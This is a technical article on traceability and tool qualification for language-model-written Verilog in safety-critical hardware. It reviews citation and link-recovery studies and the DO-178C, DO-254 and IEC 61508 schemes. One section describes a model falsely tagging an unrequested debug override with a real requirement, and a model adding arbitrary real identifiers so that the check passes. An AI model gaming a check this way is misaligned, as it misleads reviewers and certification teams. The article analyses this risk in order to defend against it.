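- The package becomes one of the design's source files. If it contains requirement titles, correcting a typo in a title creates a new version of a controlled file, and the team may have to show that the circuit has not changed.

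None of this ties the reference to the logic beside it. An engineer could rewrite B4 completely and leave `B4_REQ` as it was.

### Panda's experiment

Panda's study is a controlled test of inline citations in model-written code. It covered 70 Python tasks, from small utilities to programs with several files, and two models. Each model did each of its tasks under four conditions. In one, it had to cite requirements on every non-trivial line. In another, it received the same specification but did not have to cite anything. The other two used different specification methods, Spec Kit and OpenSpec, neither of which puts requirement identifiers in the code. Three independent runs per task and condition produced 840 implementations.

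Panda then planted faults in a copy of one implementation of each task. The faults included functions nobody had requested, unauthorised library imports and unnecessary optimisations. All the planted code passed the functional tests.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 | 50 |
| Implementations | 240 | 600 |
| Planted faults detected, with citations | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| False alarms, with citations | 0 in 60 checks | 0 in 150 checks |
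| Average similarity between runs, with citations | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| Average similarity between runs, without citations | 0.745 | 0.644 |

The detection rate was necessarily zero under the other three conditions because the script had no identifiers to check. Every implementation passed its functional tests, so the citations did not make the code measurably better or worse.

The similarity scores compare the text of the code from separate runs on a scale from 0 to 1. Citations made the code less repeatable with both models. For GLM-5-turbo, the effect was strongest on easy and small tasks and was not statistically significant on hard or large ones.

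Requiring citations appears to have changed the code itself, possibly because the model split up lines so that each would match a single requirement. Panda attributes the lower scores to the model's varying choices about where to put citations. But the citations are comments, and the measurement removes comments before it compares the code, so their placement can't lower the score directly.

Less repeatable code means more work after a change. Suppose a hardware team lowers the heater's trip temperature and has the model rewrite the whole module. If the model also restructures B3 and B5, an engineer has to recheck their links as well. It would be safer to let the model edit only B2 and to compare the new file with the old one.

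### What the detection rates measure

The script always reports any identifier that is missing from the specification, so the 86.4% detection rate mostly reflects the share of planted faults that carried a fake identifier rather than how well the script works.

Panda's protocol gave the planted lines identifiers such as REQ-099.1.1, which appeared in no specification. The faults the script missed were on lines with no citation. In the Claude study, the script found every fault in 15 of the 20 tasks, but in the worst task it found 20%. Panda also reports 100% detection for each type of fault, which is inconsistent with the overall rates unless the 100% figures leave out the uncited lines.

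The experiment never included a planted fault that cited a real requirement. This is a serious omission, because a model that adds an unrequested function has the list of real identifiers in front of it and seems unlikely to invent one. In Panda's 210 checks of unaltered implementations, neither model cited a requirement that did not exist. Those implementations contained no planted faults, so they can't show how a model would tag an unrequested function. But if it behaved the same way, it would cite a real requirement or nothing, and the script would miss the function in both cases.

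Panda acknowledges that naturally occurring faults may be harder to detect, and suggests a second check for uncited lines. The paper still recommends mandatory citations for safety-critical work because of the 86% to 88% detection rate. That rate is not a reliable estimate of the share of false links or unrequested functions the script would find in a certification team's own code.

### The debug override with a real identifier

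The heater shows what the experiment left out. Suppose a model writes the whole module under an instruction to tag every non-trivial line. It adds the debug override and tags it with OT-2, the requirement to hold the heater off after a trip:

```verilog
// B4: memory of the trip
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)            // [OT-2]
    tripped <= 1'b0;    // [OT-2]
  else if (trip_now)    // [OT-2]
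    tripped <= 1'b1;    // [OT-2]

// B6: debug override
assign heater_on = heater_ok | debug_en;  // [OT-2]
```

Line B6 violates OT-2, the requirement it is tagged with, because `debug_en` can turn the heater back on after a trip. The tag looks plausible because the line controls the heater and OT-2 is about the heater.

The script finds OT-2 in the specification and reports nothing. Running the subtraction the other way does not help either, because every requirement still has at least one line that cites it. The table shows how the outcome depends on the tag:

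| Tag on the override | Orphan script | Script that also reports uncited lines | ReqToCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifier that does not exist, such as OT-9 | Reports it | Reports it | Build fails |
| No tag | Passes | Reports it | Builds |
| OT-2 | Passes | Passes | Builds |

A matrix built from these tags would be worse than one with a gap. An empty cell in the handmade matrix drew attention to B6, but the tags give an unbroken backward trace from B6 to OT-2 to SYS-7. Someone has to compare the line of code with the text of OT-2 to find the problem.

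Reporting uncited lines could also make false links more common. If the model can run the script and revise its code until the code passes, the easiest way to fix an uncited line is to add the identifier of any existing requirement, whether or not the line implements it. An engineer in a hurry might do the same, but a model can do it for every line in seconds.

A team can reduce this pressure by giving the model an acceptable alternative, such as the tag `[NO-REQ]` for any line without a parent requirement. An engineer would then review each tagged line. Some would need derived requirements, and others would be unrequested functions. Panda did not test such a tag, so a team would have to check whether its model uses the tag where it should. It could do this by planting a few unrequested features in the instructions, such as a debug pin that no requirement mentions.

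Common faults in model-written code would also pass. If B2 counts only samples above 120 °C, its lines still cite OT-1. If the model writes an asynchronous reset where the design needs a synchronous one, the tag stays the same.

The orphan script and ReqToCode are still useful for keeping records in order. They catch misspelled identifiers and references to deleted requirements, and they would catch some cases in which a model worked from an old version of the specification. Correct tags also save reviewers time by pointing them to the requirement to compare with the code.

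### Whether a tag shows why the model wrote the line

A model may write a line of code because similar circuits usually contain it, and then tag the line with the closest requirement. Such a tag looks like an engineer's record of intent, but it doesn't record why the model wrote the line.

Some evidence suggests that models can give wrong reasons for correct conclusions about hardware code. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), models had to accept or reject hardware designs. One specification required all sequential logic to change on the rising edge of the clock, but the design used an asynchronous reset. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both correctly rejected the design, but they missed the reset fault and objected to a different line, which the compiler accepts. Someone who looked only at the verdicts would have credited both models with finding the fault.

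The benchmark also included a format in which models gave their reasons first. With this format, self-contradictions fell to zero across all 12 models, but a consistent answer can still rest on a mistaken reason.

*RTLReviewBench* tested whether models were right, not whether their stated reasons led to their verdicts. It also tested models reviewing finished code, whereas a citation comes from a model writing new code. It therefore supports only the limited conclusion that a reviewer who finds a line correct should not assume its tag is correct too.

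A closer example comes from Wang and colleagues, whose system let the model draw on records of earlier repairs to other designs and cite a record to ask for more detail. Ten repairs succeeded only when these records were available, but in two of them the model cited none. The researchers attributed those two successes to random variation between runs. The model may also have used a record without citing it, since it saw a short summary of every record at each turn, and we can't tell from the citations alone which explanation is right.

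Their system also keeps the model's explanation of a fault separate from the measured result of the repair, because a successful repair does not prove the explanation was correct. A matrix could do the same by recording the model's tag in one column and an engineer's decision about it in another.

A team can test whether a requirement influenced a line by removing the requirement from the specification, having the model write the code again several times, and checking whether the line still appears. If the override in B6 keeps appearing without OT-2, OT-2 was not the reason for it. However, a model might include `~reset` in B5 even without OT-3, because designers commonly turn outputs off during reset, and the link from B5 to OT-3 would still be true.

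The test also requires many runs. Ten runs for each of the heater's five requirements would produce 50 versions of the module, and a design with 500 requirements would need 5,000 runs. The lower repeatability that Panda found with citations would also make differences between runs harder to interpret.

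## Having a model recover the links from finished code

Once the code is finished, the model can no longer cite a requirement on each line as it writes, so the team has to recover the links by comparing the requirements with the code. *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability* (2024) gives certification as one reason a team might need links that nobody recorded at the time.

Researchers began automating link recovery in the 1990s with programs that ranked code files by the words they shared with a requirement. Those programs worked poorly when the requirement and the code used different words for the same thing, so recent work relies on language models.

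### How recovery works

Most current systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. A program splits the requirements into separate statements and the code into units, such as files, functions or Verilog blocks.
2. An embedding model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. For each requirement, the program ranks the code units by similarity and puts the top few on a shortlist.
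4. A language model reads each shortlisted pair and accepts or rejects the link.
5. If the system also scores each pair, the team sets a threshold and keeps only the pairs that reach it.

*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) uses a system of this kind, LiSSA, as its baseline. LiSSA shortlists 20 code files for each requirement. The heater controller has only 30 pairs of requirement and block, so a model could read them all. But iTrust, a healthcare program that researchers often use for testing, has 131 use cases (requirements written as a series of steps) and 226 code files, which makes 29,606 pairs. The shortlist cuts these to 2,620. LiSSA doesn't pass the other pairs to the language model, so the model can't recover any true links among them.

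### Precision, recall and the two kinds of error

Researchers score a recovery system against an answer key, a list of links that people consider true:

precision = correct links proposed / all links proposed

recall = correct links proposed / all true links

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Plain accuracy would be misleading because true links are rare. Only 286 of iTrust's 29,606 pairs are true links, so a program that rejected every pair would be 99% accurate.

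Suppose a hardware project has 600 true links, and a model recovers them with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.7. It finds 480 of the true links and misses 120. Those 480 are 70% of the links it proposes, so it proposes about 686, of which about 206 are false. Its F1 is 0.75.

The 206 false links undermine audit checks of whether the design implements every requirement and whether it contains anything nobody requested. A false link can make an unimplemented requirement look implemented, or make an unrequested block, such as the debug override, appear to have a parent requirement.

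The 120 missed links mainly matter for two other questions: which code a reviewer should read for a given requirement, and what a change will affect. If the model misses every link to a requirement, the empty cell prompts someone to investigate, but if it finds two links out of three, the matrix doesn't show that one is missing.

Missed links are also harder to correct than false ones. A reviewer can find the false links by reading all 686 proposals, but to find the missed links, they would have to check all the pairs that the system rejected or never shortlisted.

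Raising the confidence threshold removes false links but also loses true ones. *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (Huang, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured this on links between high-level and low-level requirements. The model output a confidence score for each link it accepted. Without a threshold, it found 67 of 171 true links and proposed 292 false ones. Keeping only links with a score of 1.00 reduced the false links to 96 and the true ones to 49.

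They had chosen that threshold using another part of the same industrial system, where 67% of the links that passed were correct. On the test data, only 34% were. A team that tunes a threshold on one module therefore can't assume it will work as well on the next. The threshold also allowed only coarse control, because nearly all the confidence values were 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00.

### Results for links from requirements to code

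Banerjee and colleagues ran LiSSA with GPT-5 on three Java programs: iTrust, the tourism program eTour and the drone program Dronology. They then tried GPT-5 without a shortlist, giving it the whole codebase and one requirement at a time, and telling it to prefer false links over missed ones.

| Program | True links | True links on the shortlist | LiSSA with GPT-5 | GPT-5 with the whole codebase |
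|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour | 308 | 248 | 169 correct, 145 false | 269 correct, 872 false |
| iTrust | 286 | 152 | 137 correct, 304 false | 245 correct, 1,874 false |
| Dronology | 393 | 176 | 95 correct, 111 false | 274 correct, 1,225 false |

The shortlist for Dronology left out more than half of the true links, so a better model at the next step could not have recovered them. Giving GPT-5 the whole codebase raised the number of correct links across the three programs from 401 to 788, but it also raised false links from 560 to 3,971, or about nine more for every extra correct link.

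Banerjee and colleagues also tried a debate in which one instance of GPT-5 argued for links, another argued against them and a third decided. The debate produced 682 correct links and 2,380 false ones. They used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and newer models would probably do better.

Switching to a newer model can also change the matrix in ways the team doesn't expect. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in LiSSA raised precision on all three programs but lowered recall on eTour from 73% to 55%. A certification team that reran its recovery tool after a model update could lose true links even if the requirements and code hadn't changed.

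Requirements that apply across a whole design are especially hard to trace. One Dronology requirement is that every waypoint have a longitude, latitude and altitude, and the answer key links it to 76 files. With a more cautious prompt, GPT-5 found two of those files. A hardware equivalent would be a requirement that every register have a synchronous reset, which would apply to nearly every block in the design.

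Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores in *R2Code*. In their system, a model summarises each requirement under four headings (intent, actions, conditions and outputs) and each piece of code under four matching headings, then scores how well the two summaries agree. The model then explains the link, checks the explanation against the requirement, and adjusts the score. With DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, R2Code reached a precision of 0.76, recall of 0.71 and F1 of 0.73 on iTrust. Its average F1 over five programs was also 0.73.

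These scores are not comparable with LiSSA's in the table because R2Code was tested on a different version of iTrust, with 335 requirements, 1,818 pieces of code and 1,156 true links. This version also seems much easier. The vector space model, an old word-matching method, has an F1 of 0.59 on it. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (Hey and Frattini, 2026) reports an F1 of only 0.22 for the same method on the 131-use-case version. Wang and colleagues ran a standard retrieval-based system on the same data as R2Code. That system had an F1 of 0.69 and is a fairer comparison.

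The R2Code results are also inconsistent. The cost table lists 1,156 correct links for the system on iTrust, which is every true link in the answer key, but a recall of 0.71 would mean about 815.

### How the wording of requirements affects recovery

Hey and Frattini checked 189 use cases from eTour and iTrust for 28 types of writing defect, then ran five recovery methods on them. They had enough data to analyse 16 of the defects, and 13 of those had at least a weak effect on the results. Long steps, negatives, pronouns that refer back to earlier text, and functions spread over several use cases made recovery worse. Including implementation details, which engineers usually consider a defect, tended to help.

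Some of these findings are awkward for safety engineers, whose requirements often contain negatives, such as "the device shall not restart until reset". Splitting SYS-7 into OT-1 and OT-2 makes each part easier to test, but could make the links harder to recover because two requirements now describe one function. A team could probably improve its recovery scores by putting signal names like `hot_count` into the requirements, but the requirements would then describe the design, and reviewers would lose an independent statement of what it should do.

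Because their study covered only two programs, Hey and Frattini caution against extrapolating from its results. They also used the answer key to estimate how widely a function was spread across use cases, so errors in the key would affect that finding.

### Results for links between requirements

The highest published scores come from an easier task, checking links that engineers have already made. *TVR* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used 2,132 links between stakeholder requirements and system requirements for fault codes in a car. For each link, the method gives a model three similar valid links and three similar invalid ones, then has the model judge whether the link is valid. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judgments were correct 98.87% of the time.

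About 90% of the links were valid, so a program that accepted all of them would have been right about 90% of the time. TVR caught 93% of the invalid links, which is a more useful measure than overall accuracy. With a plain prompt and no examples, the same model caught only 45%. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 91%, but it also rejected about a quarter of the valid links. To get results like TVR's, a team therefore needs links that people have already checked, preferably from the same project, and a team with no matrix won't have these.

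Niu and colleagues also used TVR to find missing links. Simple rules first cut the possible pairs to 1,919, and the model proposed links for 502 of them. The researchers checked all 502 and found 85.5% were correct. They did not check the pairs the model rejected, so recall is unknown.

All 73 false links had the same cause. Each requirement named one message that the car had to monitor and another that was the condition for starting the check. The model sometimes matched the condition instead of the monitored message. An audit sample can easily miss errors that cluster like this.

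Recovery was much less successful in Huang and colleagues' industrial test, partly because 110 of the 171 true links involved an image. A text-only system modelled on earlier work found 17 links, with an F1 of 0.11. Huang and colleagues' own system, which also reads images, found 49, with an F1 of 0.31. Hardware specifications often contain timing diagrams and state diagrams, so a text-only tool could miss links there too.

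### Who made the answer keys

All of these scores depend on the answer key. If the key omits a true link, the scoring counts that link as false when a system finds it and does not penalize a system that misses it.

| Answer key | Who made it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| eTour and iTrust, as used by Banerjee and colleagues and by Hey and Frattini | A research centre for traceability supplied the links, which people had made by hand | Hey and Frattini warn that the key may be incomplete |
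| Dronology, as used by Banerjee and colleagues | Other researchers published it | It has a different number of requirements from the version in LiSSA's original test |
| The five programs in R2Code | Public datasets, with links that people had selected | The sizes of eTour and iTrust do not match those in the other studies |
| TVR's 2,132 links | Two of the researchers, following the company's guidelines | They agreed almost perfectly before discussing their differences (a kappa of 0.96, where 1 is complete agreement) |
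| Huang and colleagues' industrial links | Two practitioners with 10 and 13 years' experience, but only one for each set of requirements | No measure of agreement, because nobody labelled a set twice |

TVR's key also gives a rare measure of how often engineers make or keep false links. The two researchers judged 219 of the engineers' 2,132 links, about 10%, to be invalid. Some had been valid until a requirement changed. A team that tests a recovery tool against its own existing matrix should check the matrix first, or it may count the tool's correct answers as mistakes.

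### IncreRTL

The tests so far used software or written requirements. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IncreRTL*, apply link recovery to Verilog. Their aim is to update a design when a requirement changes, by having a model rewrite only the affected code. To find that code, they first build a traceability matrix:

1. A language model breaks the specification into small requirements. It describes each one by its interfaces, signals, trigger conditions, behaviour and state transitions.
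2. A parser divides the Verilog into blocks without cutting through a statement.
3. Fixed rules match each part of a requirement with the corresponding type of block. Interfaces go with the module header, for example, and state transitions with the state machine. This produces the candidate links.
4. A program gives each candidate two scores. One is the number of keywords that the requirement and the block share, divided by the number of different keywords in the two together. The other is the similarity of their embeddings, which come from a model called CodeBERT.
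5. The program adds the two scores and keeps the link if the total is at least 0.6.
6. A language model reads the requirements, the code and the scored links, and adds any links it considers missing.
7. People validate all the links.

The heater example shows how lenient the threshold could be. OT-3 requires the device to hold the heater off during reset, so its keywords might be "device", "hold", "heater", "off" and "reset". Block B5, which does this, contains `heater_ok`, `reset` and `tripped`. If the program splits signal names at the underscore, B5 and OT-3 share two of their seven distinct keywords, which gives a score of 0.29. The debug override in B6 contains `heater_on`, `heater_ok` and `debug_en`. B6 and OT-3 share one of nine, which gives a score of 0.11.

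B5 therefore needs an embedding similarity of at least 0.31 to pass, and B6 needs 0.49. The embeddings would have to separate the two blocks, although both are one-line assignments about the heater. Any candidate with an embedding similarity of 0.6 passes even if it shares no keywords.

The language model in step 6 only adds links, so if B6 passes the threshold, its false link to OT-3 stays in the matrix until a person removes it in step 7. Chen and colleagues don't report the precision and recall of the links, or how many links people had to correct.

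Once the matrix is ready, the model receives the change and the linked code with its line numbers. The model rewrites that code, and a program merges it back into the file. In one example, a multiplier has to output only the upper 24 bits of its 32-bit product. The matrix links this requirement to the line that drives the output, so the model rewrites that line and leaves the multiplication logic alone.

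To test the method, Chen and colleagues built EvoRTL-Bench, which has 30 modules and 120 requirement changes. A language model wrote the changes and the revised Verilog, so they may not resemble the changes that customers and engineers ask for. The researchers compared three ways of making each change with DeepSeek-V3:

| | Model sees only the change | Model rewrites the whole design | IncreRTL |
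|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the original code | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Compiles (pass@5) | 78.2% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Works correctly (pass@5) | 56.3% | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| Tokens used, relative to the first method | 1 | 1.8 | 1.46 |

Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. IncreRTL kept the code closer to the original and used fewer tokens than rewriting the whole design, but fewer of its designs worked, which matters more to a safety team than how closely the code resembles the previous version. Chen and colleagues think full rewriting produced more working designs because the model understands the design better when it sees all the code.

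The consistency score compares the ports and structure of the new code with those of the old, so a model that returned the original file unchanged would get a perfect score. The reported figures also conflict. IncreRTL's overall consistency, 0.8123 before rounding, is higher than its score in any of the six categories of change, which is impossible if the overall figure is their average. The average weighted by the number of changes in each category is 0.72, slightly below the 0.73 for rewriting the whole design.

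None of these measurements shows whether the links were right. A false link could give the model irrelevant code that it leaves unchanged, and the final design would still pass. A missing link could hide code that has to change, but a failed test would not show whether the link or the model's Verilog caused the failure. Because people validated the matrix, even a perfect result would not have shown that the automatic steps alone could produce a reliable matrix.

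*AssertGen* (2025), another hardware system, makes more use of the circuit's structure. It traces how each signal passes through the modules, then has a model match verification objectives to sections of Verilog. This could help with requirements whose effects spread through shared signals. For the heater, it could reveal the dependencies on B4 that the matrix leaves out.

### Resemblance and purpose

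A high similarity score means that a requirement and some code have similar text. It doesn't show that anyone wrote the code to meet the requirement, or that the code meets it. Huang and colleagues likewise note that two requirements can share a screen or technical terms but specify different behaviour.

Suppose someone adds one character to B2, changing `if (temp < 8'd120)` to `if (temp <= 8'd120)`. The block now treats a sample at exactly 120 °C as cool, which violates OT-1. But its signal names, keywords and structure are the same, and its embedding would hardly change, so a recovery system would almost certainly still link B2 to OT-1.

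The language model that accepts or rejects the pair might detect the mistake, since it reads the code. However, these systems use it to judge whether the requirement and the code are related, and a faulty implementation of OT-1 is still related to OT-1. The link might count as correct by the usual definition in this research, but it would be false for certification. A recovery system with perfect precision could therefore still produce a matrix with false links.

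R2Code's extra check has a similar weakness, because the model compares its explanation of the code with the requirement, not with the code itself. If the model wrongly explained that B2 counts samples at or above 120 °C, the explanation would match OT-1 and pass.

Names and comments can also mislead a model. In one iTrust example from Banerjee and colleagues, GPT-5 with the cautious prompt found only one of six linked files, the only one whose documentation restated the use case. The researchers also found a mistranslated comment in eTour that described the opposite of what the code did, which would have misled a model that relied on it.

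Relying on comments to recover links is a particular concern when a model wrote the code, because the model may have copied phrases from the requirements into its comments. The recovery system would then be matching a requirement to its own wording. A team can test for this by removing the comments, running the recovery again and seeing which links disappear. A stricter test would also replace signal names with neutral ones, since they can mislead in the same way.

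As Schlathölter points out, all recovery methods work retrospectively. A recovered link can help a reviewer find the code to compare with a requirement, and the designer may be able to confirm the link. But the system infers it from the finished text and has no record of why the designer wrote the code.

The problem is worse if the requirements also come from the code. In *UserTrace*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which models read a finished program, write user requirements for it and link them back to the code. They designed it to help users check whether AI-generated software does what they wanted. They also warn that models without knowledge of the business tend to invent code that doesn't exist, and to describe how code works instead of what it is for.

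Requirements that a model writes from the code would make the evidence in a traceability matrix circular. For B6, a model might write "The device shall allow a debug input to switch the heater on". This requirement would match the code, so B6 would no longer appear as an orphan in the backward trace. The team should instead treat any such requirement as a question for the designers.

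## Deciding whether the model must be qualified as a tool

Tool qualification is the process of showing that a team can rely on a tool whose output nobody fully checks. Developers of safety-critical systems already qualify some code generators and test tools. A team that uses a language model has to decide separately for each use whether the model must be qualified too. A model that writes Verilog can introduce a fault into the heater controller, while errors in the trace links a model writes can only keep the team from finding a fault that is already there.

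The decision has four steps:

1. Write down what the model produces and which objective the team wants to satisfy with it.
2. Ask whether a person or another tool checks all of that output. In aviation, a complete and independent check ends the decision here, and the model can stay unqualified.
3. If the check is only partial, classify the model under the standard that applies.
4. Find out what evidence that class needs. If the team can't supply it for this model, go back to step 2 and add checks.

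Under IEC 61508, the team first classifies the tool. Checking the tool's output reduces the evidence required for the tool but doesn't always eliminate it. With current models, a team will usually have to return from step 4 to step 2 under any of the standards.

### What counts as a full check

According to the FAA's AC 20-152A, the purpose of checking a tool's output is to cover, completely and by independent means, the errors that the tool could introduce into the design or fail to detect. Under objective CD-10, the applicant proposes the check and justifies its coverage of the output. How complete that coverage must be depends on the objectives for which the team uses the tool.

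For model-written code, this means that someone compares every block with its requirements and the tests come from the requirements, not the code. A sample is not enough, because reading 10 blocks out of 100 lets the team estimate how often the model is wrong, but the team still relies on the model for the other 90.

A full check must also find the links the model missed, so the engineer has to consider every pair of requirement and block. This would take an afternoon for the heater but is infeasible for a large design.

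A team with a large design can instead claim less for the model's links. If engineers use the links only to find code to read, and confirm for themselves each link that goes into the matrix, no objective depends on the model being correct. The team then can't use the absence of a link from the model as evidence that a block is unrelated to a requirement.

### Criteria and levels under DO-178C and DO-330

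DO-178C determines when a team has to qualify a tool, and DO-330 sets out how. As Rapita Systems explains, a tool needs qualification if a team uses it to achieve a DO-178C objective without verifying its output. The required rigour depends on the software level and on which of three criteria the tool meets:

- Criterion 1: the output is part of the airborne software, and the tool could insert an error.
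- Criterion 2: the tool could fail to detect an error, and the team uses its output to eliminate or reduce other work.
- Criterion 3: the tool could fail to detect an error, but the team doesn't cut back any other work because of it.

The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL):

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
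| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the most demanding level, and Rapita Systems compares its rigour to that of level A software testing. EASA's AMC 20-115D lists the same levels in a table for converting qualifications made under the previous version of DO-178.

A model that writes code meets criterion 1. Rapita Systems gives the similar example of a generator that turns an architecture description into package or class structures. A model writing level A software would need to be qualified at TQL-1 if nobody fully verified the code.

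A model that writes trace links can't meet criterion 1, because the links are not part of the airborne hardware. If the team accepts the links as proof that all the source code traces to requirements, criterion 3 applies, because the model could fail to reveal code that has no parent requirement. Criterion 2 applies instead if the team also uses the matrix to reduce other work. For example, the team might rerun only the linked tests after a change, or skip a search for unrequested functions because the matrix shows a parent requirement for every block. This raises the requirement from TQL-5 to TQL-4 at levels A and B. At levels C and D, both criteria lead to TQL-5.

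A model that writes trace links needs no qualification if engineers verify the trace data afterwards. In that case, an applicant can fairly argue that the model meets none of the criteria, because it produces trace data and doesn't look for errors. The argument is weaker if nobody verifies the data, because the model's output is then the only evidence for the objective.

### Tool assessment under DO-254

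Verilog for an aircraft falls under DO-254, which has a flow chart for assessing tools instead of numbered criteria. The chart separates design tools, which could put an error into the hardware, from verification tools, which could fail to detect one. The FAA clarifies the chart's main steps in AC 20-152A. Fischler, Edel and colleagues (2020), in *Tool Qualification Issues for Airborne Electronic Hardware Programmable Logic Devices*, a research report for the FAA that is not FAA policy, work through it for synthesis tools. In outline, the applicant does the following:

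1. Identify the tool, including its revision and the environment it runs in.
2. Identify the process that the tool supports, and its limitations.
3. Decide whether to assess the output independently. If so, the tool needs no qualification.
4. If not, check whether it is a design tool at DAL A, B or C, or a verification tool at DAL A or B. Other tools need no qualification.
5. Look for relevant history that shows the tool works for this purpose.
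6. Without such history, establish a baseline and problem reporting for the tool, and confirm by analysis or testing that it produces correct output for its intended use.
7. For a design tool at DAL A or B, carry out a fuller design tool qualification.

AC 20-152A limits the use of a tool's history more than DO-254 alone might suggest. Under objective CD-11, the applicant has to supply enough data to show that the history is relevant and credible, so earlier use of the tool isn't sufficient by itself. For design tools, the FAA doesn't accept history as the only basis for qualification, though an applicant can use it to fill particular gaps. Like EASA, the FAA accepts DO-178C and DO-330 as guidance for tool qualification.

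Independent assessment also reduces the work in step 2. If the applicant has completely and independently assessed the output, the FAA doesn't require evidence that anyone formally assessed the tool's problem reports. This helps applicants who use language models, because a list of benchmark failures is a poor substitute for a vendor's list of known bugs.

A model that writes Verilog is a design tool and needs assessment at DAL A, B and C. If a model writes traceability links instead, it is best treated as a verification tool, because a wrong or missing link can hide an error but doesn't change the circuit. The exception is a system such as IncreRTL, which uses its links to select the code that a model rewrites. A missing link in such a system can leave old behaviour in the device, so the team should assess the whole system as a design tool.

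An applicant should get the authority's agreement before relying on an exclusion in step 4 to avoid qualifying a link-writing model. DO-254 excludes tools that assess whether verification testing is complete, "such as in an elemental analysis", which arguably includes a model that links tests to requirements. But the FAA calls the wording misleading. For code coverage tools, it accepts the exclusion only if the tool assesses whether requirements-based tests have exercised the code, and not whether those tests cover the requirements. A link-writing model is used to assess whether tests cover the requirements.

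The review of synthesis and layout reports under CD-5 has no useful counterpart for a language model. A model can write a report on its work, but that report is also generated text and may describe a synchronous reset that isn't in the code.

### Tool classes in IEC 61508

The second edition of IEC 61508 sorts "off-line support tools", which engineers use during development, into three classes. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the safety company UL Solutions, gives the definitions and examples:

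| Class | What the tool can do to the executable code | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output can't contribute to the code, even indirectly | Text editor, requirements tool without code generation, configuration control |
| T2 | It supports testing or verification and can fail to reveal a defect, but can't directly create one | Test harness generator, coverage tool, static analysis tool |
| T3 | Its output can contribute to the code, directly or indirectly | Optimising compiler |

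These classes come from Part 3, so an FPGA team that borrows them needs its assessor's agreement, as it does for the traceability tables. Part 2's design measures often require tools that are "proven in use", which is hard to show for a model released a few months ago.

A model that writes code is T3, even if it runs inside a text editor, which is T1, and an engineer decides whether to accept each suggestion. EL-Sayed's T1 examples exclude design tools that generate code, and an accepted suggestion goes straight into the design. A team whose editor update adds a code-writing assistant may therefore have turned a T1 tool into a T3 tool without noticing.

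The class of a model that writes trace links is less clear. Requirements management tools, which store links that people chose, are T1. A model that generates the links fits T2 better if the team relies on the matrix to find unimplemented requirements or unrequested code, because the model then supports verification and can fail to reveal a defect.

The choice matters because a T1 tool needs very little evidence. EL-Sayed considers it a deficiency of edition 2 that a team can classify a tool as T1 from its description alone, even if the tool's errors could affect safety. Edition 2 doesn't require a risk assessment of how the team uses the tool. A developer who classifies the model as T1 may therefore follow the wording of edition 2 but miss the main risk.

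### What an assessor asks for

The CASS template gives assessors checks based on the tool requirements. At every SIL, the template calls for a tool to have either a certificate for developing safety products or a record of reliable use. For T2 and T3 tools, the developer needs documentation that clearly defines the tool's behaviour and any constraints on its use. The developer must also assess how much the project relies on the tool and how the tool's failures could affect the executable software.

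The developer chooses a countermeasure for each way the tool could fail. CASS suggests avoiding known bugs, restricting which functions engineers use, checking the outputs, and using different tools for the same purpose. A team without good evidence about its language model would have to rely mostly on checking the outputs.

For a T3 tool, the developer also has to show that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation, possibly through successful use on similar work. The developer has to keep a validation record with the tool version, the functions tested, the test cases, and every failure with its cause. Under CASS, the test cases should reflect how the project uses the tool, so a team whose designs contain many state machines should test the model on state machines.

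CASS has an extra item for automatic code generators. If a generator takes design models as input, the developer must validate the models used to test it, typically with a model checker. These test models must be at least as large and varied as the project's own. A model checker can't process natural-language requirements, so a team using a language model would have to propose another validation method.

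Finally, configuration management has to record the tool's version, its parameters and scripts, and which items it produced. The team must be able to reconstruct any baseline. For a language model, the record would include the full prompt, the sampling settings, and any files or search results the model received.

Each new version also needs qualification. CASS lets a developer reuse earlier evidence if the new version is compatible with the other tools and unlikely to contain new faults, but warns that nobody can assume complex tools such as compilers meet the second condition. It would be even harder to assume this of a retrained language model. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) identifies requalification as a particular problem for fast-changing models because the process is slow and expensive.

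CASS suggests testing a new compiler by rebuilding an earlier version of the application and comparing the test results. A heater team could similarly have a new model rewrite revision 14, then run T1 to T4 on the result. If the model added a debug override, though, all four tests would still pass.

### Annex H in the third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 replaces this scheme with a risk-based one. IEC's February 2025 committee draft of Part 3 contains a normative Annex H on confidence in support tools. EL-Sayed described the approach a few months before that draft, so the final values may differ.

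The developer first chooses a tool impact class (TIC). TIC3 is for tools that automatically transform or generate something and can introduce errors into a safety function. TIC2 is for tools that are meant to detect errors but can miss them. TIC1 is for tools whose errors have a negligible impact compared with human errors, and these tools need no qualification.

The developer then considers the effect on functional safety, graded from 1 to 4 in line with the SIL, and how the team would detect the tool's errors. The result is a minimum level of usage confidence, from TUS-1 to TUS-4:

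| Impact class | Safety impact | Team detects errors in the tool's direct input or output | Team detects errors in data derived from it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIC2 | 1 or 2 | None | TUS-1 | TUS-1 |
| TIC2 | 3 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-2 |
| TIC2 | 4 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 |
| TIC3 | 1 | None | TUS-1 | TUS-1 |
| TIC3 | 2 | None | TUS-1 | TUS-2 |
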